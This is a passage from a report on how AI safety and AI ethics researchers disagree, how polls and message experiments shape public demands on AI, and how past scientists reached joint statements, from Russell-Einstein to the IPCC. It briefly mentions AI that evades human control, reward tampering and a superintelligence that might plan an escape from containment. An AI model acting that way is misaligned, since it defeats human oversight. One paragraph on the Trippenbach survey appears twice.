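Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the conflict, which is too strong for many of these papers. Someone testing whether an image classifier works in fog has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the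 model's reasons and changed their own scores where those reasons convinced them, so the later figures aren't an independent check.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some use in all four approaches. Confrontation can expose whose evidence people take seriously, although it can turn into attacks on motives. Disengagement lets researchers get on with their work, but it leaves each side with a crude view of the other. Coexistence, like Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements, can hold a broad coalition together and present a united front to regulators, but researchers miss problems that fall between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging, but only on particular research problems. They think merging the two communities might be neither possible nor desirable, because independent groups notice different things.

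The two fields already study many of the same problems, including how to explain an AI system's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how systems fail when conditions change, and how criminals might misuse them. Both also study how to find out what people value and build it into a system. About 30% of bridging papers and 31% of confrontational ones deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers, so the question of whose values AI should follow both connects and divides the fields. Racial disparity, facial recognition and people's ability to appeal automated decisions remain almost entirely ethics subjects, while self-improving AI and tampering with reward signals remain safety subjects.

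In the 163 papers that weren't disengaged, a second model recorded 1,254 instances of a paper discussing a particular risk or remedy. The paper endorsed it in 71% of these instances, accepted it with conditions in 26% and contested it in only 1.4%, though nobody checked the model's judgements independently. Papers that discuss the race between AI developers largely agree that it undermines precautions, and differ mainly over whether anyone could credibly promise to cooperate. Attention to public oversight is more uneven between safety and ethics. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from safety discussed how to give overseers knowledge and legal authority, but only one of the 21 from ethics did.

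*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports a high level of agreement among its contributors about what to study. It cautions that better tools for managing risk would do little by themselves to distribute AI's benefits fairly or to check power, two of the ethics researchers' main concerns.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in safety, ethics and related fields and interviewed 17. They grouped the researchers by type of work and asked each to rate four dangers, including biased decisions and human extinction. Technical, governance and social researchers gave similar ratings of how serious the dangers were, although governance researchers thought them more imminent. Technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines and valued studies with human participants less than social researchers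 did. One interviewee said that the safety and ethics communities use different methods but that "the mental structure is the same".

Most of these people had attended a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so they were probably friendlier to the other side than their colleagues were. Even so, they show that researchers can agree on how serious a danger is and still prefer to work separately because they trust different kinds of evidence.

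### How far beliefs explain requests

For someone who fears a catastrophe, the case for a ban depends on how much the ban would reduce the danger, and none of these surveys included a question about that. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% but expects a ban to reduce it only to 55%, because some countries would cheat. Another puts the chance at 20% and thinks a ban would cut it to 5%. The second researcher expects the ban to reduce the risk by 15 percentage points, three times as much as the first does. Someone who knew only their estimates of 60% and 20% would probably guess wrong about which of them supports a ban.

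Risk estimates could therefore be poor predictors of what people ask for even if beliefs explained nearly everything, because the beliefs that matter might be about remedies. Field's results suggest that beliefs about whether people can control AI explain a good deal of the difference between experts who want AGI soon and those who don't. The evidence is weaker for people who are already worried. Summit attendees who expected AGI at different dates tended to have different research priorities, but nobody asked them what they would demand of a government. The example of Gebru and her co-authors shows that people can also support the same measure without sharing the belief behind it.

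*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports another divide, based on 25 interviews with experts. Researchers at the leading companies regularly discussed the possibility that AI would improve itself faster and faster, with their superiors' encouragement, while academics were consistently sceptical of it. The interviewees still tended to treat the automation of AI research as a high-priority risk, because it would speed up all the others. They doubted that "red lines", limits that developers must not cross, would work as governance, and preferred measures that make companies' work more transparent.

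## Polls and experiments on how audiences respond

An AI-risk group that wants binding safety standards can cite a poll in which two thirds of voters agree with it, and so can a group that wants a ban on superintelligence. Both polls can be accurate, because people's answers depend on which other options the pollster offers. People can also agree with a statement without caring much about it or acting on it.

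### How the choices on offer change the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's online poll of 1,007 likely American voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Each of the main questions offered a choice between two of three policies. Under "mandatory standards", companies would have to build guardrails into their most advanced models, including protection against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control. The second policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's "until research proves them safe". The third was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

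Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban.

Other pollsters asked about a single proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,004 likely voters on whether they agreed with the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, including its conditional prohibition on superintelligence. In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. According to Common Dreams, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it.

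| Poll in 2026 | What voters had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June | Mandatory standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| June | The ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| June | Whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| February | Whether to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
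| September | Whether to pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |

The same voter could give the majority answer to every question. Suppose she likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. She would pick standards over the ban and the ban over no regulation. If asked only whether she supports a ban, she may compare it with current rules, which she considers weak, and say yes. The June results suggest that many people think this way. Since 63% chose the ban over no regulation and only 21% chose it over standards, at least 42% of voters must prefer the ban to no regulation but not to standards.

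A question about data centres shows the same effect more clearly, because the institute kept the wording of the ban identical. The ban had 57% support when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

The proposals also differ in what they would stop. A ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would cover next year's ordinary chatbots, while a ban on superintelligence might not affect them. The June question described standards that deal with bioweapons and loss of control. Someone who campaigns for a ban because she thinks no standard could do that would object that the question assumes such standards are possible.

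All three pollsters have some stake in the subject. The AI Policy Institute designed and ran its own poll, and the Future of Life Institute published its poll to support its own declaration. Neither names an outside sponsor. Common Dreams doesn't report whether anyone commissioned the September poll.

The Future of Life Institute's summary also slightly overstates its figures. It says that more than eight in ten voters back human oversight, reject careless development and want companies held accountable for harm. In the full results, 85% agreed that people should be able to override AI systems, but only 72% chose legal responsibility for companies over a lighter approach. The often-quoted figure of 80% to 10% comes from a choice between two long descriptions of the future. One combined human control with privacy, protection for children, limits on concentrated power and accountability, and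 the other offered fast progress and few rules. A voter who cared only about protecting children would probably have picked the first, so the 80% doesn't measure support for any single item.

Both polls have more sampling error than you would expect from their number of respondents. A simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but after weighting, the June poll's margin was 4.2 points and the February poll's was 4.7. The polls are therefore about as precise as simple random samples of 545 and 435 people. The extra error matters little for a result like 69% to 9%, but it does matter for small differences between parties.

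Polls by news organisations have had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% said so in October to the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a poll by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. The public unease that advocacy groups reported was evidently real, though their wording may have raised the percentages.

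AI-risk groups therefore don't need to agree on one request for each to find a majority, but two requests can compete. If Congress seriously considered binding standards, support for a ban might fall, as it did for data centres. Advocates of standards would be content with that, but people who think standards are useless have a reason to keep them off the agenda.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

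Some AI ethics researchers object to extinction warnings because they expect the warnings to draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Of the participants, 1,500 lived in Britain and the rest lived in the United States.

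Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

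The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. If they distract people, the last three rows should be negative.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
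| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Running many tests makes a few chance results likely, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this. Only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained statistically significant. The best evidence for distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, just missed the usual threshold after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential catastrophe, and that immediate harm was more likely.

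This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, but a newspaper has one front page and a regulator has a limited staff. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in two of the experiments, which force a choice, but their main results concern the separate ratings.

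*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings influence funding, expertise or regulators' priorities, which the ethics researchers' complaint was largely about. Testing that complaint would require tracking grants, hearings and regulators' staff time before and after a prominent warning.

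### Agreeing, caring and acting

In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The countries and questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people will agree AI is an extinction risk when someone mentions it but won't think of it on their own.

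*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The researchers also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond poorly to dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

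Trippenbach and his co-authors want to mobilise the public around everyday harms, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which has signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. An independent test would be more convincing, though their preference doesn't make the results wrong. The survey also dates from June 2025, before the AI accidents and warnings of summer 2026.

That preference doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent test would be more convincing. The survey also dates from June 2025, before the AI accidents and warnings of summer 2026.

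Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a larger test in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on LessWrong, the researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The group's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who join a campaign. The group's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation.

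The order is informative, but the essay doesn't explain how many people a score of 100 represents, so the real difference could be large or small. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the researchers randomly assigned what participants read, not how angry they felt, so the angry participants may have been more willing to act anyway.

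The essay also compares about 300 people at a PauseAI march in London with more than 1,800 signatures on a Pennsylvania town's petition against a data centre. The comparison is poor because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march.

Extinction mobilised people least in both message tests, but the tests differed on which message worked best. Jobs ranked near the top in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but well below the environment in the British trial. In an experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and his colleagues, negative information about AI's environmental impact made people more favourable to regulation, which gives the environmental message some support. It hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the information. But neither is a disliked rival, so this doesn't show how an AI ethics supporter would react to the same words from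 an AI company.

People can also act without changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers used AI to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The persuasion strategies raised signing by 16 to 24 percentage points. Their effects on support for the petition varied far more, from almost nothing to a quarter of a standard deviation, and some were not significant. A campaign seeking immediate signatures may therefore need a different message from one seeking lasting agreement.

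### What a talk at Harvard can and cannot show

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A longer conversation followed, in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then there were questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the views of 89 audience members before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

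People chose from seven ranges, and the average answer, calculated from the midpoints of those ranges, rose by about 6 percentage points. The median rose from 50% to 70% because it moved up one range, from 40–60% to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

Chance alone would rarely produce 29 rises and 6 falls, so the event probably changed what some people wrote down. Without a control group, no one can tell why. Soares's arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have felt that a higher answer was expected after the talk. Answering the same question twice may also have made some reconsider. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure, and Soares had an interest in the result as the speaker and co-author of the book.

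The audience was also unusual in that 93% already agreed before the talk that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If unconvinced people left early, results from the 89 who answered both would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

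Newcomers appeared to change their views most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people impressed by new arguments might have underestimated how much they had known before.

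A better test would randomly assign volunteers to one of two talks held at the same hour and ask everyone the same questions that evening and again a month later. The difference between the groups would show the effect of this talk compared with the other. The test still couldn't show how people who would never volunteer for a talk on AI would respond.

### When experts disagree in public

If visible disagreement makes the public doubt a danger, groups have a reason to settle on one message even when several messages work well on their own. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, tested this on 1,000 Americans by varying how much scientific agreement they read about. Reading about even a small minority of sceptical scientists reduced support for environmental policy. Support was highest among people who were told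 nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests they had assumed scientists agreed.

A joint statement might therefore help less than its organisers hope. Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that a stronger consensus would not raise support unless sceptics became almost silent, and no statement by AI-risk groups will silence Yann LeCun or Jensen Huang. A statement could even reduce support among people who had assumed that experts agreed, if it made them notice the debate.

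The experiment was about scientists who doubted that a problem existed. MIRI and Anthropic both say that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they disagree mainly about remedies. A voter might find this disagreement reassuring because both organizations agree on the danger, or might conclude that nobody knows what to do. An experiment that showed some people a dispute about the danger and others a dispute about the remedy would help to distinguish these reactions.

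### Whether radical groups help or hurt moderates

The radical flank of a movement is its most confrontational part. It might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the public think everyone in the movement is an extremist. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested both possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 Americans in total.

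Simpson and colleagues had each participant read about two groups. They varied the first group's demands and tactics separately, and the second group was always the same moderate organisation. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

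Violent tactics by radicals increased support for moderates in both experiments. Average support for the moderate climate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to act on its behalf rose from 48.9 to 53.1. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 out of 7. Support for the radicals fell. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

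That last result matters for groups worried about AI, because they differ more in their demands than in their tactics. PauseAI's marches are peaceful, so these experiments give little reason to think its call for a pause makes a request for safety tests look more moderate to the public. Legislators might react differently, because they choose between written proposals and may treat tests as a compromise.

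Simpson and colleagues also point out that their design favoured the moderates. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast obvious, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. In politics opponents do try, as Zvi Mowshowitz complained they had done with the pause letter, and this could shrink or reverse the effect. The petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house was a radical tactic, and its effect on safety advocates probably depends on whether the public sees the attacker as one of them.

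Later research on climate protest supports part of this account. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which people thought disruptive protesters more immoral than moderate ones and supported their group less. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial that compared 2,573 people who had each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests with 649 who had read none. The readers became more likely to mention the environment as an important issue. A disruptive AI protest might similarly make people see the subject as more important while reducing support for the protesters, which would be worthwhile for a group that cares more about getting AI onto the agenda than about its own popularity.

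## How scientists who disagreed reached common statements

Scientists have several times published a common text while still disagreeing about politics, the size of a danger or what governments should do. Four well-known cases are the 1955 manifesto on nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, the genetic engineering rules biologists agreed on at Asilomar in 1975, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

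| | Manifesto, 1955 | Asilomar, 1975 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | IPCC, since 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Communism, and whether to ban nuclear weapons before agreeing on inspections | How dangerous the new experiments were | How much ozone would disappear, and who should cut what | How much the climate will change, and what to do |
| Left out | Which side was to blame | Biological weapons, gene therapy, wider ethics | The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole | Policy recommendations |
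| Who drafted | Russell, with changes from Communist scientists | Five organisers | Government negotiators | Scientists, then government delegates |
| How they decided | Each person signed or refused, and could add a footnote | Votes by show of hands | Agreement between governments, then ratification | Governments' consensus on every line of the summary |
| Request | Governments should settle disputes without war | Match precautions to risk, and defer a few experiments | Halve the use of the main ozone-destroying gases | None |
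| What followed | The Pugwash conferences | American guidelines in 1976 | A nearly complete phase-out | Regular reports, and three climate treaties |

### Communists and anti-Communists in one document

In early 1955 Russell, a philosopher and lifelong critic of Soviet communism, wanted scientists from both sides of the Cold War to warn the world about the hydrogen bomb. The two sides disagreed about disarmament as well as communism. The Soviet government and its allies in the peace movement wanted to prohibit nuclear weapons first, while Western governments insisted on inspections first. Each position suited its side, because the West had more nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had more soldiers.

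*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) avoided this dispute by dealing mainly with war. It promised "no single word which should appeal to one group rather than to another". It argued that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, so neither side could gain from one. It asked governments to acknowledge this publicly and find peaceful ways to settle their disputes. It blamed nobody for the arms race and proposed no system of inspection.

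Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, a history based on Russell's letters, shows how much bargaining went into this neutral text. Russell thought a ban on nuclear weapons would be useless in wartime, because both sides would immediately start building them again. He still added a paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce them, and admitted doing so "to conciliate Communist opinion". He kept it consistent with his own view by calling such an agreement only a first step. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, signed after Russell let him specify in a footnote that any reduction must be balanced and cover all armaments, which was close to the Western position.

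The hardest negotiations were with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist who led the pro-Soviet World Peace Council. At his urging, Russell met Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist in London. They dropped a proposal for a neutral commission on the effects of nuclear war and added a call for a conference of scientists. Einstein died on 18 April, a week after agreeing to sign. Nobody could change the text after his death without losing his signature, but Joliot-Curie kept asking for changes.

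Russell recalled in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969) that Joliot-Curie's envoy arrived from Paris at 11.30 on the night before the press conference. Sometime after midnight, Russell and the envoy agreed to put Joliot-Curie's objections in footnotes. One footnote renounces war only "as a means of settling differences between States", which seems to leave room for revolutions. Most petitions on AI have no place for such reservations, though the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute made one for itself by publishing a supplement to the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

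Russell chose the signers as carefully as the wording. Einstein had told him that people with known politics, such as Joliot-Curie, could sign if others from the opposite side balanced them. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and was one of the 11 signers, recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that Russell cared more about political balance than about Nobel prizes.

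The signers were less balanced than Russell had hoped. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* lists the 15 scientists he proposed to Einstein. Only five of them signed, and those who did not included a Soviet physicist, an Indian physicist and a Chinese geologist. Leopold Infeld of Poland was the only signer from a communist country.

Some of those who refused to sign objected more to the other signatories than to the text. The American chemist Harold Urey told Russell that he didn't mind Communists from communist countries but disliked those from democratic ones. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn distrusted peace resolutions because the Soviet side had used them as propaganda. Otto Hahn, a German chemist, refused because of the number of Communists and Easterners on the list, although he was helping to organise a very similar appeal from Western scientists.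 Their letters are good evidence that people sometimes refuse to sign a text because of who else has signed it, since they gave Russell this reason at the time.

Hahn's appeal, the Mainau Declaration, came out six days after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and offers a rough comparison. According to Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, 52 Nobel laureates eventually signed it, but it had less impact because it lacked Einstein's name and included only non-Communists. We can't tell how much the manifesto's political balance contributed to its greater impact, because the dying Einstein's signature might have made any manifesto famous.

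Governments did not renounce war, but the conference the signers had called for took place in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. It brought together 22 scientists from ten countries and became a series of private meetings between East and West. The organisers had to keep turning down allies to protect the meetings' reputation. In 1960 the Soviet government invited Pugwash to a congress on disarmament in Moscow, and Rotblat persuaded his colleagues to decline. Alexander Topchiev, the Soviet scientist who had delivered the invitation, thanked him privately for opposing it.

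McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* credits Pugwash with a crucial role in negotiating the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call its influence on policy a "thorny question". They also doubt that the scientists ever set aside their national loyalties, though they think the belief that scientists could do so helped to build trust.

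### Biologists who agreed on precautions but not on danger

Twenty years later, biologists disagreed about a danger from their own research. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine genes from bacteria with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object that the combined DNA might get into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Berg put off that part of the work because he couldn't be sure it was safe. By 1973 other researchers had made it much easier to produce recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different species.

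In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully about a third kind, which put animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

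Many scientists protested the halt, but *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that everyone observed it. The 2023 pause letter on AI failed, but in very different circumstances. The 11 people who signed the 1974 letter were leaders in the research and were giving up experiments of their own. The field was small, had no products to sell yet and got most of its American funding from one agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The letter also specified exactly which experiments to stop.

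The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, 155 people attended, including 21 from the news media. Working groups had written papers beforehand, and at the end of the third day the five organisers drafted a statement. On the last day the participants debated it section by section, amended it and voted by show of hands. The organisers then rewrote it to fit the votes and later written comments. They left out one section, on how to monitor compliance, because the participants hadn't discussed it and it mainly concerned American institutions.

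The participants at Asilomar didn't have to agree on how dangerous the work was. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledged that their assessments might differ, then proposed that containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". The lowest of their four levels called for laboratory coats and no eating, drinking or smoking at work, while the highest called for air locks and a shower each time researchers left. They also said that a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, should wait.

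The most useful precaution was to weaken the bacteria so that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. This helped people who disagreed about the danger. Suppose an accident releases a million bacteria. One scientist thinks each survivor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming somebody, and another thinks the chance is one in a billion. If all the bacteria survive, the first expects about 1,000 cases of harm and the second expects 0.001.

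Now suppose they use a weakened strain of which only one bacterium in 100 million survives, the standard that the American guidelines later set for one type of containment. The first scientist then expects only one case of harm per 100,000 such accidents. The two still disagree by a factor of a million, but the first has much less reason to stop the experiment, and the second loses only some time and convenience. Participants designed safer strains in unscheduled workshops during the meeting.

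The formula narrowed the dispute to which experiments belonged at which level. The organisers described the levels as provisional, so a sceptic could accept strict rules because he expected experience to relax them. A worried colleague could let research resume because the rules would start out strict. Berg says some notable participants still spoke against the conclusions. They couldn't block the conclusions because the meeting decided by voting.

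The prospect of outside regulation gave the participants another reason to compromise. Berg wrote that they had a stake in letting the science go forward and in "not leaving the rules" to others, though he was the main organiser and was writing almost 30 years later. According to the summary statement, national bodies in many countries were already preparing codes of practice.

Politicians intervened in recombinant DNA research despite the agreement among scientists. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH for most of that time, describes about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to get courts to forbid the experiments. Congress never passed a law, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own rules in 1977. The NIH issued guidelines in July 1976 and could enforce them by withholding grants, according to the National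 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years as evidence accumulated that the dangers were small.

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting left biological warfare, genetic screening, gene therapy and modified crops off the agenda. Berg defends the omission, arguing that these uses were still far off, while laboratories were about to carry out the risky experiments. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the organiser of a reunion held 25 years later reports that participants there agreed the meeting had succeeded only because it was limited to safety.

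Berg doubts that the same method would work on a subject where people already have money at stake or hold irreconcilable ethical views. Both were true of AI by 2017, when AI researchers met at Asilomar to write their own principles. The containment formula also works only if what is in the laboratory cannot plan an escape, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that this would be true of it.

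### A treaty that governments could tighten

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. The chlorine this releases could destroy ozone, which shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFC manufacturers disputed the theory, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

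Better science did not quickly settle the matter. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It lowered its estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, so people who wanted to wait could point out that the problem seemed to be shrinking.

Governments also disagreed about remedies. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and, with Canada and the Nordic countries, wanted others to do the same. The European Community had limited its capacity to produce CFCs and proposed that everyone adopt such a limit. Both sides signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs.

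Two and a half years later, governments agreed on cuts. One change was that they now had a joint scientific assessment. Countries had relied largely on their own expert reports, so each government could quote the one it liked. In 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies published an assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries. It left the size of future ozone losses uncertain, but showed that CFCs were accumulating in the atmosphere and that continued growth in emissions could cause serious losses. Negotiators who doubted any particular estimate of the losses could still accept that emissions shouldn't grow without limit.

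The British Antarctic Survey had meanwhile reported in May 1985 that springtime ozone over its station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, the sun or changing winds had caused it. The negotiators didn't wait for an answer and based their case on the joint assessment, although the ozone hole made the public more anxious. Aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine came out just after governments had signed the treaty.

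**Substitutes made CFC limits easier for industry to accept.** In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. That September an American industry group accepted the idea of international limits. DuPont was in a good position to sell the new chemicals, so its support doesn't show that it had come to share the environmentalists' fears. Some users, such as electronics firms that learned to clean circuit boards with water, later found that they needed no special chemical.

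The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries signed in September 1987, required a freeze on the main CFCs and then a 50% cut by the end of the century. The figure was a political compromise between American negotiators, who had sought cuts of about 95%, and the European Community, which had at first wanted little more than a freeze. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply, and limits on trade with non-members gave every country a reason to join.

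The negotiators also planned for the treaty to change. Expert panels had to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. A two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption could bind every party to steeper cuts in a gas already on the list, without a new round of ratification. Adding a new gas still required an amendment that each country had to ratify. A government that thought a 50% cut was too weak could therefore sign without giving up on a complete phase-out.

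In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer ones. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The technology panels helped, because they included industry engineers who could tell governments where CFCs had become easy to replace. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties to the treaty agreed to reduce those too. Scientists now expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

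These elements arrived within a few years of one another, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The assessments helped governments accept a first cut, substitutes gave industry less reason to resist it, and the rules for revision made later cuts easier. The stronger evidence of 1987 and 1988 also mattered. DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs days after an international panel reported in March 1988 that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well.

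In the earlier example of five groups and four requests, group E had to decide whether accepting binding tests would lead to a ban or would persuade legislators that their work was finished. The first step agreed at Montreal did lead to a phase-out, and a timetable for reviewing it helped. If a law on AI tests set no date for revision, group E would have much less reason to hope that the tests would lead to a ban.

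### Governments that approve every line

Two United Nations agencies set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess what scientists know about climate change. It does not recommend policies. Volunteer scientists write long chapters and answer comments from other experts and from governments. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without rewriting them. The scientists also draft a short Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates then approve line by line, usually over several days, trying to reach consensus on each sentence. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters.

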